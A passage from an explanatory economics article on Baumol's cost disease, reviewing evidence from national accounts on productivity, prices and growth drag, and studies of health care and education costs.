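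If productivity in stagnant services grew by 1% a year instead, the income effect would be 1% and the price effect 0.5%. Stagnant services would come to dominate spending, and growth would then settle at 1%. In this example, a luxury service whose productivity grows by less than about 0.67% a year cannot dominate spending, because its dominance would slow the income growth that demand for it depends on.

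This is strong protection against a complete halt in growth, though a fall from 2% to 1% would still be a large loss. It relies on the two kinds of services being substitutes. With σ below one, the price effect would push spending in the same direction as the income effect, and stagnant services would come to dominate spending however slowly they improved. In simulations based on the post-war United States, Duernecker and colleagues found that the shift between sectors will slow productivity growth less in future than it has so far. One reason is that the goods sector has already shrunk to about a fifth of the American economy, which leaves few workers to move out of it.

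### How real GDP can slow while every sector keeps improving

Real GDP measures the quantity of output. One way to calculate it is to value every year's output at the same prices, as in the last column of the shirts and lessons table. American statisticians instead use a chained index, comparing each year only with the year before. They weight each product's growth by its share of spending in those two years, then multiply the yearly results together. A product therefore counts for more as its share of spending rises.

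The following example has a constant workforce, no capital and σ of 0.5. Productivity grows at constant rates of 3% a year in goods and 1% in services.

| | Now | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services' share of spending | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| Growth, chained index | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Growth, at today's prices throughout | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Growth, at the prices of year 100 throughout | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

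With a chained index, growth slows from 2% a year to about 1.5% because the slower sector's weight has increased, as in the 1967 model. Productivity growth has not slowed within any industry.

Over the century, people end up with 10.8 times as many goods and 4 times as many services. Total output grows by a factor of 7.4 at the starting prices, 5.8 by the chained index and 4.8 at the final prices. If σ is 0.5 and tastes do not change with income, the chained figure correctly measures the rise in living standards. When σ is below one, people cannot easily substitute goods for services, so each further increase in goods is worth less to them. Valuing output at the starting prices ignores this and overstates the gain. If tastes do change with income, no single index measures living standards exactly.

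The slowdown is therefore real. Progress in goods adds proportionally less each year to what people value. But living standards in the example never stop rising, though they rise at a slower rate. A fall in measured GDP growth also can't show by itself that innovation has weakened, because a change in what people buy can cause the same fall.

The choice of units also reconciles Baumol with Ngai and Pissarides. In their economy with a quarter of output invested, growth measured in capital goods stays at 3% a year, but growth in a chained index, which averages capital goods and consumption, would slow from 2.25% to 1.5%. Such a slowdown is gradual enough to be hard to see. When Ngai and Pissarides plotted American income per person since 1929 in units of manufactured goods, the line looked almost the same as the official chained series.

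## What national accounts show about prices, shares and growth

National accounts are the official statistics from which governments calculate GDP. They divide the economy into industries and record each one's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Statisticians also estimate each industry's prices, hours worked and, in some countries, capital. Economists can use these figures to check Baumol's argument industry by industry.

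### Tests on American industries

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, drew six hypotheses from the 1967 model. He tested them on up to 67 American industries from 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus 2006), a working paper that a journal published in 2008. Five compare industries with one another. Prices should rise faster in industries where productivity grows slowly. Real output in these industries should keep pace with that of other industries, so they should take a growing share of both spending and employment. Wages should rise at the same rate in all industries. The sixth hypothesis, the growth disease, concerns the whole economy.

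Nordhaus compared industries to estimate how much prices, output, employment and pay differ when an industry's productivity grows one percentage point a year faster. In the industries with the best data, prices rose almost one point a year more slowly for each extra point of productivity growth (a coefficient of about −0.97), as in Baumol's description of the cost disease. Nordhaus concluded that "consumers capture virtually all the gains from technological change".

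An industry's real output grew about 0.76 percentage points a year faster for each extra point of productivity growth. Baumol had assumed a fixed ratio of outputs, which would make that figure zero. Buyers responded to falling prices by buying more of the progressive industries' products, but not quite enough to make up for the lower prices, so spending shifted towards stagnant industries, though only weakly.

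Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in one industry and 1% in another. Nordhaus's coefficients imply that after fifty years, the faster industry's price will have fallen by 62% relative to the slower one's, its relative output will have slightly more than doubled, and its relative revenue will have fallen by about 19%. With relative output unchanged, relative revenue would also have fallen by 62%. If only prices affected what people bought, these figures would imply a σ of about 0.8. But rising incomes also affect purchases, and a growing market may itself help an industry raise productivity, so the figures cannot establish σ.

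Wages hardly responded to an industry's own productivity. The coefficient was about 0.04, so if one industry's productivity grew two percentage points a year faster than another's for fifty years, its wages would end up only about 4% higher than the other's. This supports Baumol's assumption that wages in different activities move together.

Outside manufacturing, progressive industries tended to add workers more slowly than stagnant ones, as Baumol had predicted, but within manufacturing they tended to add workers faster. Growth in hours worked equals growth in output minus growth in output per hour, so an industry with rising productivity gains workers only if its sales rise even faster. Manufacturers may achieve this because their customers can easily switch between similar products. A manufacturer that becomes more efficient can win sales from its rivals, including foreign ones, even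 while manufacturing as a whole loses jobs to services.

Errors in the price indexes can produce the price coefficient by themselves. Suppose an industry's revenue grows by 5% a year, with one point coming from higher prices and four from more or better output. If statisticians miss two points of quality improvement, they will record prices rising by 3% and output by 2%. Measured productivity growth is then two points too low and measured price growth two points too high. Industries that differed only in the size of such errors would show a price coefficient of exactly −1 and an output coefficient of 1.

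Nordhaus therefore ran separate tests on 28 industries, mostly in manufacturing, whose output he considered relatively well measured. The −0.97 comes from these tests. So the best evidence that productivity gains lower relative prices comes mainly from factories, and it applies less to the schools and hospitals that worried Baumol.

### Measuring the growth disease with fixed shares

To measure the effect on the whole economy, Nordhaus used a method from his earlier work on American productivity. Nordhaus (2002) defined the "pure productivity effect" as the growth that would occur if every industry kept its original share of nominal output. The "Baumol effect" is the difference that changes in those shares make to growth.

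In his study of Baumol's diseases, Nordhaus averaged the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) across industries from 1948 to 2001, weighting each industry by its share of nominal output in a chosen year. Average TFP growth was 1.49% a year with the 1948 shares and 0.85% with the 2001 shares. The shift in shares had therefore lowered annual TFP growth by 0.64 percentage points by the end of the period. Over 53 years, TFP would grow by a factor of about 2.2 at the higher rate and less than 1.6 at the lower one.

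That is a large effect, considering how weakly spending shifted from progressive to stagnant industries in the regressions. One likely reason is that a regression can count a tiny industry as heavily as a huge one, while the fixed-shares calculation depends mostly on the large ones. The calculation also includes every shift in spending toward stagnant services, including any that occur because people have become richer or older, or because the government has expanded. These shifts slow growth just as much, but they are not evidence of a low σ.

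The 0.64-point loss comes from comparing the first year's mix of industries with the last year's. Calculating the growth the country actually lost over the whole period requires comparing the first year's mix with each year's mix and averaging the losses. If shares shift steadily, this average loss is about half as large. The choice of comparison alone can make estimates of the growth disease differ by a factor of two.

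### Switzerland, Japan and Europe

The economist Jochen Hartwig repeated Nordhaus's tests for Switzerland and Japan. *'Baumol's Diseases'* (Hartwig 2010) covers 42 Swiss industries from 1990 to 2007, and *Further insights into 'Baumol's disease' in Japan* (Hartwig 2019) covers 46 Japanese industries from 1973 to 2005. The table compares his average coefficients with the American ones and with two versions of the theory. Each number is the difference in yearly growth associated with one extra percentage point of productivity growth.

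| | Theory, fixed output ratio | Theory, σ = 1 | United States | Switzerland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | −1 | −1 | −0.97 | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| Real output | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Nominal output | −1 | 0 | Slightly negative | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Employment | −1 | 0 | About −0.3 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Pay | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

In all three countries, real output grew faster in progressive industries than in stagnant ones, while employment shifted towards the stagnant ones. Real output in each country is closer to the σ = 1 column than to the fixed ratio. The main difference is in prices. Swiss industries passed on only about a fifth of their productivity gains to customers, so progressive industries took a growing share of spending instead of a shrinking one.

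The clearest example is Swiss finance, where productivity rose by 3.8% a year between 1991 and 2007 but prices also rose, by 3.5% a year. The sector's share of nominal output grew from 3.8% in 1990 to 9.2% in 2007. Over the same years, the share of health and social work, where productivity barely grew, rose from 4.9% to 6.1%. Since pay in finance did not follow productivity either, Hartwig thought the gains had probably gone to profits, but he said he was puzzled that wages were a rising share of Swiss GDP.

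Hartwig found no growth disease in Switzerland. Weighting industries by their 1990 shares gives annual growth of 1.22% from 1990 to 2007, while weighting them by their 2007 shares gives 1.62%. However, these figures measure growth in output, whereas Nordhaus had averaged growth in productivity. An industry that expands by hiring more people raises the Swiss figure without becoming more productive. The result also relies heavily on finance, where Hartwig noted severe measurement problems. It does show that spending in a rich country can go 17 years without shifting towards stagnant industries, though Hartwig left open whether this would continue.

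Japan had a clear cost disease but only a faint growth disease. According to Hartwig, an earlier study by Nishi found that the shift between industries "silently undermines Japanese economic growth", but by a minuscule amount. Hartwig himself had found a strong growth disease in the European Union, although prices there responded less to productivity than in Japan. He and Krämer also checked Oulton's argument that services sold to other firms can raise growth, and found that in the G7 countries this effect was too weak to cancel the growth disease.

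Şen (2020), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease*, made similar calculations for a group of developed countries from 1970 to 2015. On average, the shift between industries reduced annual productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points and accounted for about 20% of its slowdown. The drag tended to shrink as countries developed. In most of them, progressive services such as retailing, transport, telecommunications and finance made up a stable 25% to 33% of the economy.

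### Was the disease cured after 1995?

In 2003, before Nordhaus's tests appeared, Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth declared the problem over in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, subtitled *"Baumol's Disease" Has Been Cured*. American output per hour had grown by only 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1995, and the rate then doubled. They found that productivity had accelerated in 15 of 22 service industries, so a boom in one or two of them could not explain the change.

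In the same article, Triplett and Bosworth traced the acceleration to investment in information technology, greater use of inputs bought from other firms, and faster growth in TFP. In other work, they calculated that service industries accounted for 80% of information technology's contribution to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001. Computers had raised output per hour mainly in the industries that used them. By the time they wrote a later paper, *Services Productivity in the United States*, output per hour in services had been growing as fast as in the rest of the economy.

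They were describing the average service industry, but the growth disease depends on how industries differ and which of them gain spending. Duernecker and colleagues calculated that between 1947 and 2019, labour productivity grew by 4.7% a year in broadcasting and telecommunications and 2.8% in wholesaling, but by only 0.1% in hospitals and nursing homes. The average for services can therefore rise while spending continues to move towards the services with the slowest growth.

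The same study extends the fixed-shares calculation to 2019. It measures labour in efficiency units (hours adjusted for workers' skills), so its growth rates exclude the gains from a better educated workforce. The drag in the table is the extra growth the United States would have had if industry shares had stayed at their 1948–52 levels. All figures are percentage points a year.

| | TFP growth | Drag on TFP growth | Labour productivity growth | Drag on labour productivity growth |
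|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.15 | −0.08 |
| 1959–69 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 2.40 | 0.15 |
| 1969–79 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.44 | −0.20 |
| 1979–89 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| 1989–99 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.46 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.39 | 0.23 |
| 2009–19 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Whole period | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.16 |

The changing mix of industries slowed labour productivity growth most in the 1990s, the decade in which services supposedly recovered. Growth was faster than in the 1980s, but it would have been faster still with the old mix. The acceleration then faded, and growth fell to 0.45% a year in the 2010s. Duernecker and colleagues found that even progressive services slowed down, mostly after 2000.

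This later slowdown came from slower progress within industries, not from the growth disease. Labour productivity growth fell by 0.94 percentage points between the 2000s and the 2010s, and with the old industry shares it would have fallen by a full point, from 1.62% to 0.62%. Part of the earlier slowdown fits Baumol's argument. TFP growth fell by 0.82 percentage points between the 1960s and the 1980s, but with fixed shares it would have fallen by 0.54, so the shift between industries accounts for roughly a third of the fall.

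TFP in 2019 would have been 18% higher if industry shares had stayed as they were around 1950. The change in shares slowed labour productivity less than it slowed TFP, partly because many industries with slow productivity growth have high output per worker. Moving a worker into one of them raises output immediately, even though it reduces growth later. Industries with slow TFP growth also tended to add more capital per worker.

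The drag on growth has shrunk since the 1980s, which counts against Baumol's prediction that growth would gradually approach zero. But this is not necessarily good news, because the drag depends on the gap in productivity growth between fast and slow industries as well as on how spending shifts between them. If the fast industries slow down, the gap narrows and the drag falls without making the country better off.

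### Why the future drag may be small

In the model of Duernecker and colleagues, substitution within services limits the growth disease. They fitted the model to American data for 1947–2019 and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.27 between goods and services and 1.03 between progressive and stagnant services.

They inferred the higher value from a change in spending around 1970. Before then, both the price of stagnant services relative to progressive ones and relative spending on them were rising. Afterwards the relative price rose faster, but the spending ratio levelled off. If the two kinds of services were complements (σ below one), the faster price rises should have made the spending ratio grow more quickly. They concluded that rising incomes were shifting demand towards stagnant services while rising prices were shifting it away, and that the two effects roughly balanced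 after 1970.

In household surveys from 1999 to 2015, with about 87,000 observations, a household with 1% more to spend bought roughly 1.12% more of the stagnant services and 1.07% more of the progressive ones. As in the long-run data, stagnant services were the greater luxury and the two kinds were substitutes.

The model's projections to 2089 assume that productivity in each sector and the supply of labour keep growing as they did from 1999 to 2019. Labour productivity growth slows from 0.81% a year in 2019–39 to 0.74% in 2069–89. If productivity in stagnant services stopped growing, it would slow from 0.73% to 0.65%, still a drop of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

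The decline of the goods sector caused most of the past drag on growth. The sector's share of value added fell from 45% in 1947 to 20% in 2019, and in the model it falls only another nine points by 2089. The model also puts stagnant services at 60% of all services in 2089, almost exactly their share in 1947.

An estimate of 1.03 is so close to one that the aggregate data barely distinguish the two. The authors acknowledge that a version with σ at exactly one and no difference in income effects fits the data almost as well, and they rely on the household surveys to reject it. The distinction matters in the very long run, when even a small departure from one decides which services take over, but it matters less for the next seventy years, because the balance between the two kinds of services changes very slowly anywhere near σ = 1. In the simulation, both still employ a large part of the workforce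 after several hundred years.

The forecast also assumes that the same industries stay slow. Of the 37 service industries in the study, 15 switched categories between the first and second halves of the period, 11 of them from progressive to stagnant. These 15 were mostly small and together made up about a fifth of services. Baumol thought that technology determined whether an activity was progressive or stagnant, and the record for the other four-fifths is broadly consistent with that. His original example, the performing arts, fits less clearly. The statistics group it with spectator sports and museums, and productivity in this group grew by 1.46% a year, enough to count as progressive, but the figure does not show whether string quartets became more productive.

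Şen reached a similar forecast for other developed countries. In a typical country, the slowdown forecast for the next 60 years is about half as large as the one from 1970–95 to 1995–2015. Both forecasts cover only the effect of spending moving between industries. Growth could still be low, since the American model starts from progress of less than 1% a year.

### Slow services as a refuge for surplus labour

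In Baumol's explanation, schools must raise pay because factories are raising theirs. Mendieta-Muñoz, Rada and von Arnim (2019), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share Across Sectors*, doubt that this describes the United States since about 1980. They studied 14 sectors of the private economy from 1948 to 2017. As Baumol had predicted, workers moved into sectors where productivity grew slowly, prices there rose relative to prices elsewhere, and productivity growth in the whole economy declined. But in sectors where productivity grew quickly, pay stopped keeping up with it.

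The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, rose by 8.8% of its initial level between 1948 and 1979 and then fell by 6.6%. The change is clearest in manufacturing. It supplied 46% of the contribution of productivity growth before 1979 and 44% afterwards, but its part of the contribution from real pay fell from 40% to 20%.

Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues explain this with an idea from the development economist Arthur Lewis. In 1954 Lewis described poor countries in which farms have more workers than they need. Factories can hire these workers without raising pay, so profits rise and the modern sector expands until the surplus runs out. They suggest that the United States has been going through a "reverse-Lewis" shift, in which factories and other fast sectors shed workers, who end up in lower-paid service jobs. Because so many people are available at low pay, the workers who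 remain in the fast sectors have little power to demand higher pay.

Nordhaus and Hartwig found that wages in different industries grow at similar rates. That would be true whether wages all keep up with overall productivity or all fall behind it, so the regressions on pay cannot show which is happening. The relative price of services with slow productivity growth rises in both cases, so the cost disease does not depend on how closely wages follow productivity.

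The surplus-labour account, however, would explain slow productivity growth differently. An employer who can always find cheap workers has less reason to invest in saving labour, so productivity in some services may grow slowly because labour is cheap, not because the work is hard to improve. In that case, a tighter labour market could speed up productivity growth in those services.

The evidence for this account is indirect. The study breaks changes in the labour share into components, which shows where pay fell behind but not why. Import competition and weaker unions are other possible causes. The study also excludes government, which employs many of the teachers and police officers in Baumol's original argument, because of the way statisticians calculate its output.

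### When statisticians count inputs as output

Public schools don't sell lessons, so their output has no market price. Statisticians often value such services at what they cost to provide. Suppose a school spends 3% more than last year because teachers' pay has risen by 3%, and it has the same number of teachers working the same hours. After adjusting for higher pay, its measured output is unchanged. Hours are also unchanged, so measured productivity growth is zero.

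When a school's output is measured by an adjusted count of its inputs, its measured productivity growth is zero whether its pupils learn 10% more or 10% less. The accounts cannot show whether an activity measured this way is stagnant, because the method assumes that it is. The method also makes the price of the service rise in line with wages, as Baumol's model predicts. In the American data that Duernecker and colleagues used, productivity in state and local government changed by −0.01% a year over seven decades. It is impossible to tell from this figure alone how much of the result reflects actual government productivity and how much comes from the method.

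The problem is less severe for services with market prices. Statisticians know how much customers spent, but must decide how much of any price increase reflects better quality. Measured productivity in American restaurants and bars fell by 0.5% a year, which over seventy years would reduce the output from a given amount of labour by about 30%. Duernecker and colleagues suggest that expensive restaurants, which use more labour for each meal, may have gradually replaced cheap ones. If the accounts include the extra labour but not the better food and service, productivity appears to fall.

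Measured productivity growth can be negative for other reasons. Stricter regulation can raise the labour needed for a given output, and firms may keep workers they do not fully use. Adjusting hours for skill also lowers measured growth when an industry hires better educated people without producing more. But it is hard to believe that productivity really fell in so many services for seventy years.

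Duernecker and colleagues examined how their forecast would change if unrecorded quality improvements explained part of the gap between price increases in stagnant and progressive services. If these improvements explained half of the gap, forecast labour productivity growth up to 2089 would be 1.05% a year instead of 0.78%, and the slowdown between the first and last twenty years would shrink from 0.07 to 0.05 percentage points. The exercise assumes that statisticians have underestimated improvements in stagnant services, and would not apply where they had overlooked a decline in quality.

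Baumol's evidence that services such as health care take a growing share of money and workers comes from nominal spending and hours worked. Neither requires an estimate of quality, so the trend is not a product of faulty price indexes. The rise in relative prices and the size of the growth disease are less certain, especially for government services. Finding out whether a school has become more productive, for example, requires measuring what its pupils learn.

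## Whether stagnant productivity explains the cost of health care and education

Health care takes between a sixth and a fifth of American GDP, and its share has risen for decades in nearly every rich country. *Health Care Spending Growth Has Slowed* (Smith, Newhouse and Cuckler, 2022) estimates that health spending grew 2.0 percentage points a year faster than GDP from 1970 to 2019. At that pace, health care's share of GDP doubles every 35 years. The rise slowed markedly after 2009, as did the rise in American medical prices relative to other prices. The rise in health care's share may since have resumed. *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (Haver Analytics, 2025) reports that health spending takes a larger share of GDP across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than before the pandemic. Since the end of 2023, employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as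 fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan.

Education has also become more expensive. Bates and Santerre (2013) report in *Is the U.S. Private Education Sector Infected by Baumol's Cost Disease?* that American private schools spent nearly $9,000 per pupil in 2010–11, more than three times as much as in the late 1960s after adjusting for inflation. A year at a private college, including room and board, cost about $32,000, more than double the earlier figure. Tuition increases have slowed since then, and in the early 2020s published fees at American public universities rose more slowly than prices in general.

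The cost disease can explain only part of such increases. If staff hours per pupil stay the same, a school's real cost per pupil rises only as fast as real pay. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year since the late 1940s, excluding gains from a better educated workforce. Doubling over 42 years requires growth of 1.7% a year, so rising pay could account for most of the increase at private colleges. Tripling requires more than 2.6% a year, and pay rising at 1.5% would account for a little over half of that. The rest must have other causes, such as more staff per pupil, better qualified staff, or more expensive buildings.

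### The standard test in health care

Statisticians cannot easily measure the price or the productivity of medical care. Hartwig (2008), in *What drives health care expenditure?*, devised a test that needs neither. If Baumol was right, any wage growth that productivity growth does not absorb should show up mainly in the costs of stagnant services. Economists call this excess the Baumol variable, and the test estimates

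growth of health spending = λ × (wage growth − productivity growth) + other influences

with wages and productivity measured for the whole economy. In Hartwig's reading, λ is one if the cost disease works in full and zero if it does not work at all.

Hartwig applied the test to 19 OECD countries and found robust evidence for Baumol's explanation. *Does the U.S. health care sector suffer from Baumol's cost disease?* (Bates and Santerre, 2013) applied it to the 50 American states from 1980 to 2009. It found that health costs grew faster when wage increases exceeded productivity gains, even after controlling for fixed differences between states and separate trends in each. Other studies applied the method to Canada, China and sub-Saharan Africa, and *Estimating the drivers and projecting long-term public health expenditure* (Medeiros and Schwierz, 2013) applied it to the public health budgets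 of the European Union.

The most extensive recent version is *Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care* by Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2024). They ran tens of thousands of regressions on data for 23 countries from 1971 to 2019, using different combinations of control variables. The Baumol variable and GDP growth were the most robust correlates of health spending. In the simplest models, λ was between 0.65 and 0.69 with ordinary regression and between 0.72 and 0.80 with a method that gives less weight to unusual observations.

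Celebi and colleagues also took up an objection from Swiss government advisers, who accepted that the cost disease might affect nursing homes but doubted that it affected hospitals full of advanced equipment. Averaged over many regressions, λ was 0.69 for acute care and 0.92 for long-term care. Baumol would have expected this difference, since long-term care consists largely of personal attention. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because they tested it by treating each regression as a separate observation, although all the regressions use the same countries and years. When they compared the two kinds of care directly in the simpler models, they found little sign that the effect differed.

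### What the Baumol variable measures

The 1967 model shows why the test is contentious. The table describes an economy in which productivity grows by 2% a year in the progressive sector and not at all in the stagnant one, while money wages rise by 2% a year. All rows below the first are in per cent a year.

| Stagnant sector's share of workers | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, whole economy | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
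| Baumol variable | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Growth of unit cost in the stagnant sector | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| General inflation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Baumol variable after removing inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit cost in the stagnant sector grows by 2% in every column, while the Baumol variable triples between the first and the last. The two are equal only if everyone works in the stagnant sector. The Swiss economist Carsten Colombier pointed this out and adjusted the variable for the sector's share of employment. With the adjusted variable, he found in *Drivers of Health Care Expenditure: Does Baumol's Cost Disease Loom Large?* (2012) that the cost disease affects health care only to a minor extent. *Drivers of Healthcare Expenditure: What Role does Baumol's Cost Disease Play?* (2017) put the effect at 15% to 40% of its full potential in 20 OECD countries between 1970 and 2010. Colombier concluded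 that governments have more room to restrain health spending than Baumol had implied.

Celebi and colleagues think the small estimates come mainly from the adjustment, which reduced the coefficient by a factor of about ten in one Canadian study. If health care employs a tenth of the workforce, dividing the variable by health care's share makes it ten times larger and the coefficient ten times smaller. But the model uses the combined share of all stagnant activities. If half of all workers were in such activities and a researcher used health care's tenth instead, a complete Baumol effect would appear as a coefficient of 0.2. Estimates with the adjusted variable have ranged from 20% to 80% of the increase in health spending, depending on which industries count as stagnant, so I would not rely on any single figure in that range.

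The last two rows of the table show a more basic difficulty. In Baumol's economy all income is wages, so the excess of wage growth over productivity growth is inflation. Health spending in current money will tend to rise with inflation whatever happens to hospital productivity. Hartwig recognised this risk and removed general inflation from both sides of the equation. Celebi and colleagues note that this reduces the excess to the growth of the wage share, the part of GDP that goes to employees. The wage share never changes in the 1967 model, so the adjusted variable would always be zero and the test could not detect the cost disease in the economy Baumol described.

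Real economies also have profits, so the wage share moves. When pay outruns productivity, labour-intensive services are affected more than factories, and a positive λ is reasonable evidence of that. But this would happen even if productivity grew at the same rate in every industry. The test also explains little of the long rise in health spending. In the data that Celebi and colleagues used, the average yearly change in the wage share rounds to zero, so a coefficient of 0.7 accounts for almost none of the average growth in spending. The coefficient describes how spending changes from year to year, when the wage share typically rises or falls by a couple of per cent. The researchers describe their results as conditional correlations, and the coefficients were considerably lower when they used the previous year's wage share.

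Atanda, Menclova and Reed (2018), in *Is health care infected by Baumol's cost disease?*, used a two-sector model to derive a different test. Higher productivity in the whole economy should raise both health care's share of workers and its relative price, while higher demand for other products should reduce health care's share of workers and leave its relative price unchanged. They found little support for these predictions in data on 28 OECD countries from 1995 to 2016 and 14 groups of American industries from 1947 to 2015.

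Much of the disagreement is about trends. Productivity, medical prices and health employment have all risen for decades, and any two series that rise together will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Once Atanda and colleagues corrected for this, most of the apparent evidence disappeared. But the correction might also hide a real effect, because the cost disease is itself a slow trend. Hospital pay can lag behind other pay for years, and governments set many health budgets in advance, so the effect might be hard to detect in annual changes. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust correlations between trends, but weaker evidence that the mechanism is absent.

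Two of the same economists re-examined the original study in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease* (Atanda and Reed, 2020). They reproduced Hartwig's numbers but concluded that he had tested the wrong hypothesis, and that his procedures strongly reject Baumol's explanation when applied to the right one. Hartwig responded in the same journal that year with *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease. A Reply to Atanda and Reed*, and he and his co-authors were still using the test in 2024.

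A Dutch study, Pomp and Vujic's *Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect* (2008), used labour productivity instead of the wage share. It found that 1% more labour productivity in the whole economy goes with about 0.5% more real health spending. This measure is closer to Baumol's argument, which starts from productivity in other sectors. However, higher productivity also makes people richer, and richer people buy more medical care.

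### Income, new treatments and other rival causes

Smith and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a method that the economist Robert Solow had used to study growth. Solow measured how much of American growth came from extra labour and capital, and attributed the rest to technology. Smith and colleagues estimated how much income, ageing, insurance and medical prices contributed to the growth in health spending, and attributed the rest to new treatments. Baumol's mechanism is captured by the contribution of medical prices. They assumed a price elasticity of −0.1, so a 10% rise in the relative price of care reduces the quantity people use by about 1% and raises spending by about 9%.

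An earlier calculation by the same group attributed 28% to 43% of the growth in American health spending between 1960 and 2007 to rising income alone, and another 13% to 27% to income and technology acting together, since a richer country is more willing to pay for expensive new treatments. The group estimated this combined effect by comparing how strongly spending follows income across countries before and after removing the changes that all countries share in a given year, assuming that new medical technology reaches them all at about the same time.

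Health economists have long favoured new treatments as the explanation for rising health spending. In a survey in the 1990s, 81% of American health economists named technology as the main cause. Published estimates of its contribution range from 10% to 75%, though most fall between 25% and 50%. Estimates can vary this widely when technology is measured as a residual, the growth left over after other causes are counted, because it includes any error in measuring those causes. Before 1996, official figures implied that medical productivity in the United States had been falling for decades. Smith and colleagues found this implausible and substituted their own upper and lower limits. If medical price inflation is one percentage point a year lower than the official figure, about 0.9 points of spending growth is attributed to new treatments instead of prices.

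Insurance looks less important, at least directly. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which varied how much families paid for their care, found an elasticity of −0.1, which means that halving the part of the bill that patients pay raises spending by only about 7%. But an experiment on individual families cannot show what happens when nearly everyone is insured and manufacturers know that someone will pay for the next expensive device. Insurance may still have encouraged the new treatments that appear in the residual.

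Older people use more care, so ageing raises spending, but by less than a simple comparison of age groups suggests. Much of a person's lifetime care comes in the final months. When death rates fall, fewer people of any given age are close to death, so average spending at that age falls. The American part of the study adjusts for this and still finds that ageing pushed up health care's share of GDP after 2009.

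Market power is harder to assess. *Intangibility and Productivity in Public Service Healthcare* attributes the weak performance of health care more to the rising price of medicines than to labour productivity, and argues that Baumol's two sectors are too crude to describe it. Hospitals, drug companies and insurers that face little competition can charge more. But to raise prices faster than costs for half a century, they would have to keep widening their margins. If margins rose from 5% to 15% of the price over fifty years, prices would end up about 12% higher, or roughly 0.2% a year. Smith and colleagues had no data on margins and assumed they did not change over the long term. Market power could matter more if it raises pay, for instance because limits on medical training keep doctors scarce.

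The slowdown in health spending growth after 2009 helps distinguish between these explanations. Smith and colleagues attribute it to the temporary loss of income in the recession, slower growth in relative medical prices, and a shift in innovation towards treatments that save money. If this shift persists, it will reduce annual growth in health spending by 0.8 percentage points. *Cyclical vs structural effects on health care expenditure trends in OECD countries* (2018) finds that the slowdown began in the early or mid-2000s, before the financial crisis, in many of the 22 countries it covers, and attributes slightly less than half of it to the business cycle.

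Slower medical inflation is by itself consistent with Baumol's account, because the sharp fall in American productivity growth in the 2010s should have slowed the rise in relative medical prices. Tighter payment rules would have had the same effect. The shift towards cost-saving treatments fits the account less well, because it implies that medicine can become cheaper to provide when hospitals and insurers have an incentive to cut costs.

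### Counting patients' health as output

All these calculations depend on how a hospital's output is defined. Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart attacks a year and 80 of the patients survive. Ten years later, with the same staff and equipment, 88 survive. Productivity has not changed if output is measured in treatments, but it has risen by 10% if output is measured in survivors. A new drug that keeps patients out of hospital can reduce productivity measured by admissions, if the remaining staff each treat fewer, sicker patients.

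Pricing the treatment of a whole illness, instead of each visit, test or night in hospital, is a step towards measuring results. The dissertation *Baumol's disease and health care inflation* did this with American survey data for 2003–2011. It found that official figures overstated medical inflation by up to one percentage point a year, but that for some groups of patients medical prices still rose much faster than other prices. Productivity growth differed from one illness to another.

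In *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States*, Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) compared spending on 80 conditions among elderly Americans with the value of the health that patients gained between 1999 and 2012. By their measure, productivity in medical care rose by 1.5% a year. Most of the gain came from care for heart disease and strokes, while care for joint and back problems became more expensive without making patients noticeably healthier.

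That figure is about the same as long-run productivity growth in the American economy, and far above the 0.1% a year that the national accounts show for hospitals and nursing homes. It depends on the value placed on an extra year of life, and on how much of the improvement in health comes from medicine rather than from other causes, such as less smoking. But even with generous allowances for both, it is hard to call the treatment of heart disease stagnant.

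Evidence that more spending improves health does not show that health care has become more productive. Gallet and Doucouliagos combined the results of many studies and found that 10% more health spending is associated with about 1.3% lower mortality and 0.4% longer life expectancy, or roughly four months for someone who would otherwise live to 80. These figures describe the benefit of buying more care, whereas productivity rises only when the same amount of care produces better results.

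Better results do not necessarily relieve the budget either. The hospital in the example still has the same number of nurses, and their pay rises with pay elsewhere. Its cost per patient grows as Baumol said it would, although its cost per life saved grows more slowly. A finance ministry has to find the money whether or not results improve, but the public gets more for it when they do.

### Schools and colleges

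Class sizes are a better test of Baumol's explanation than spending is. Higher productivity in factories makes teachers more expensive relative to goods, which should lead schools to use fewer of them per pupil. It also makes parents and taxpayers richer, which should lead schools to use more. Both effects can raise spending, so spending alone doesn't show which is stronger. Chen and Moul (2014), in *Disease or Utopia?*, found that higher manufacturing productivity significantly reduced the number of teachers per pupil in the United States. The price effect that Baumol described evidently outweighed the effect of higher incomes.

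The finding also limits what the cost disease can explain. American public schools had about 27 pupils for each teacher in 1955 and about 16 in the 2010s. That change alone raised the number of teachers per pupil by nearly 70%, and with it the cost of teaching a child. If rising productivity elsewhere pushes schools to employ fewer teachers, something else must explain the increase, such as special education, union agreements or parents' preference for small classes.

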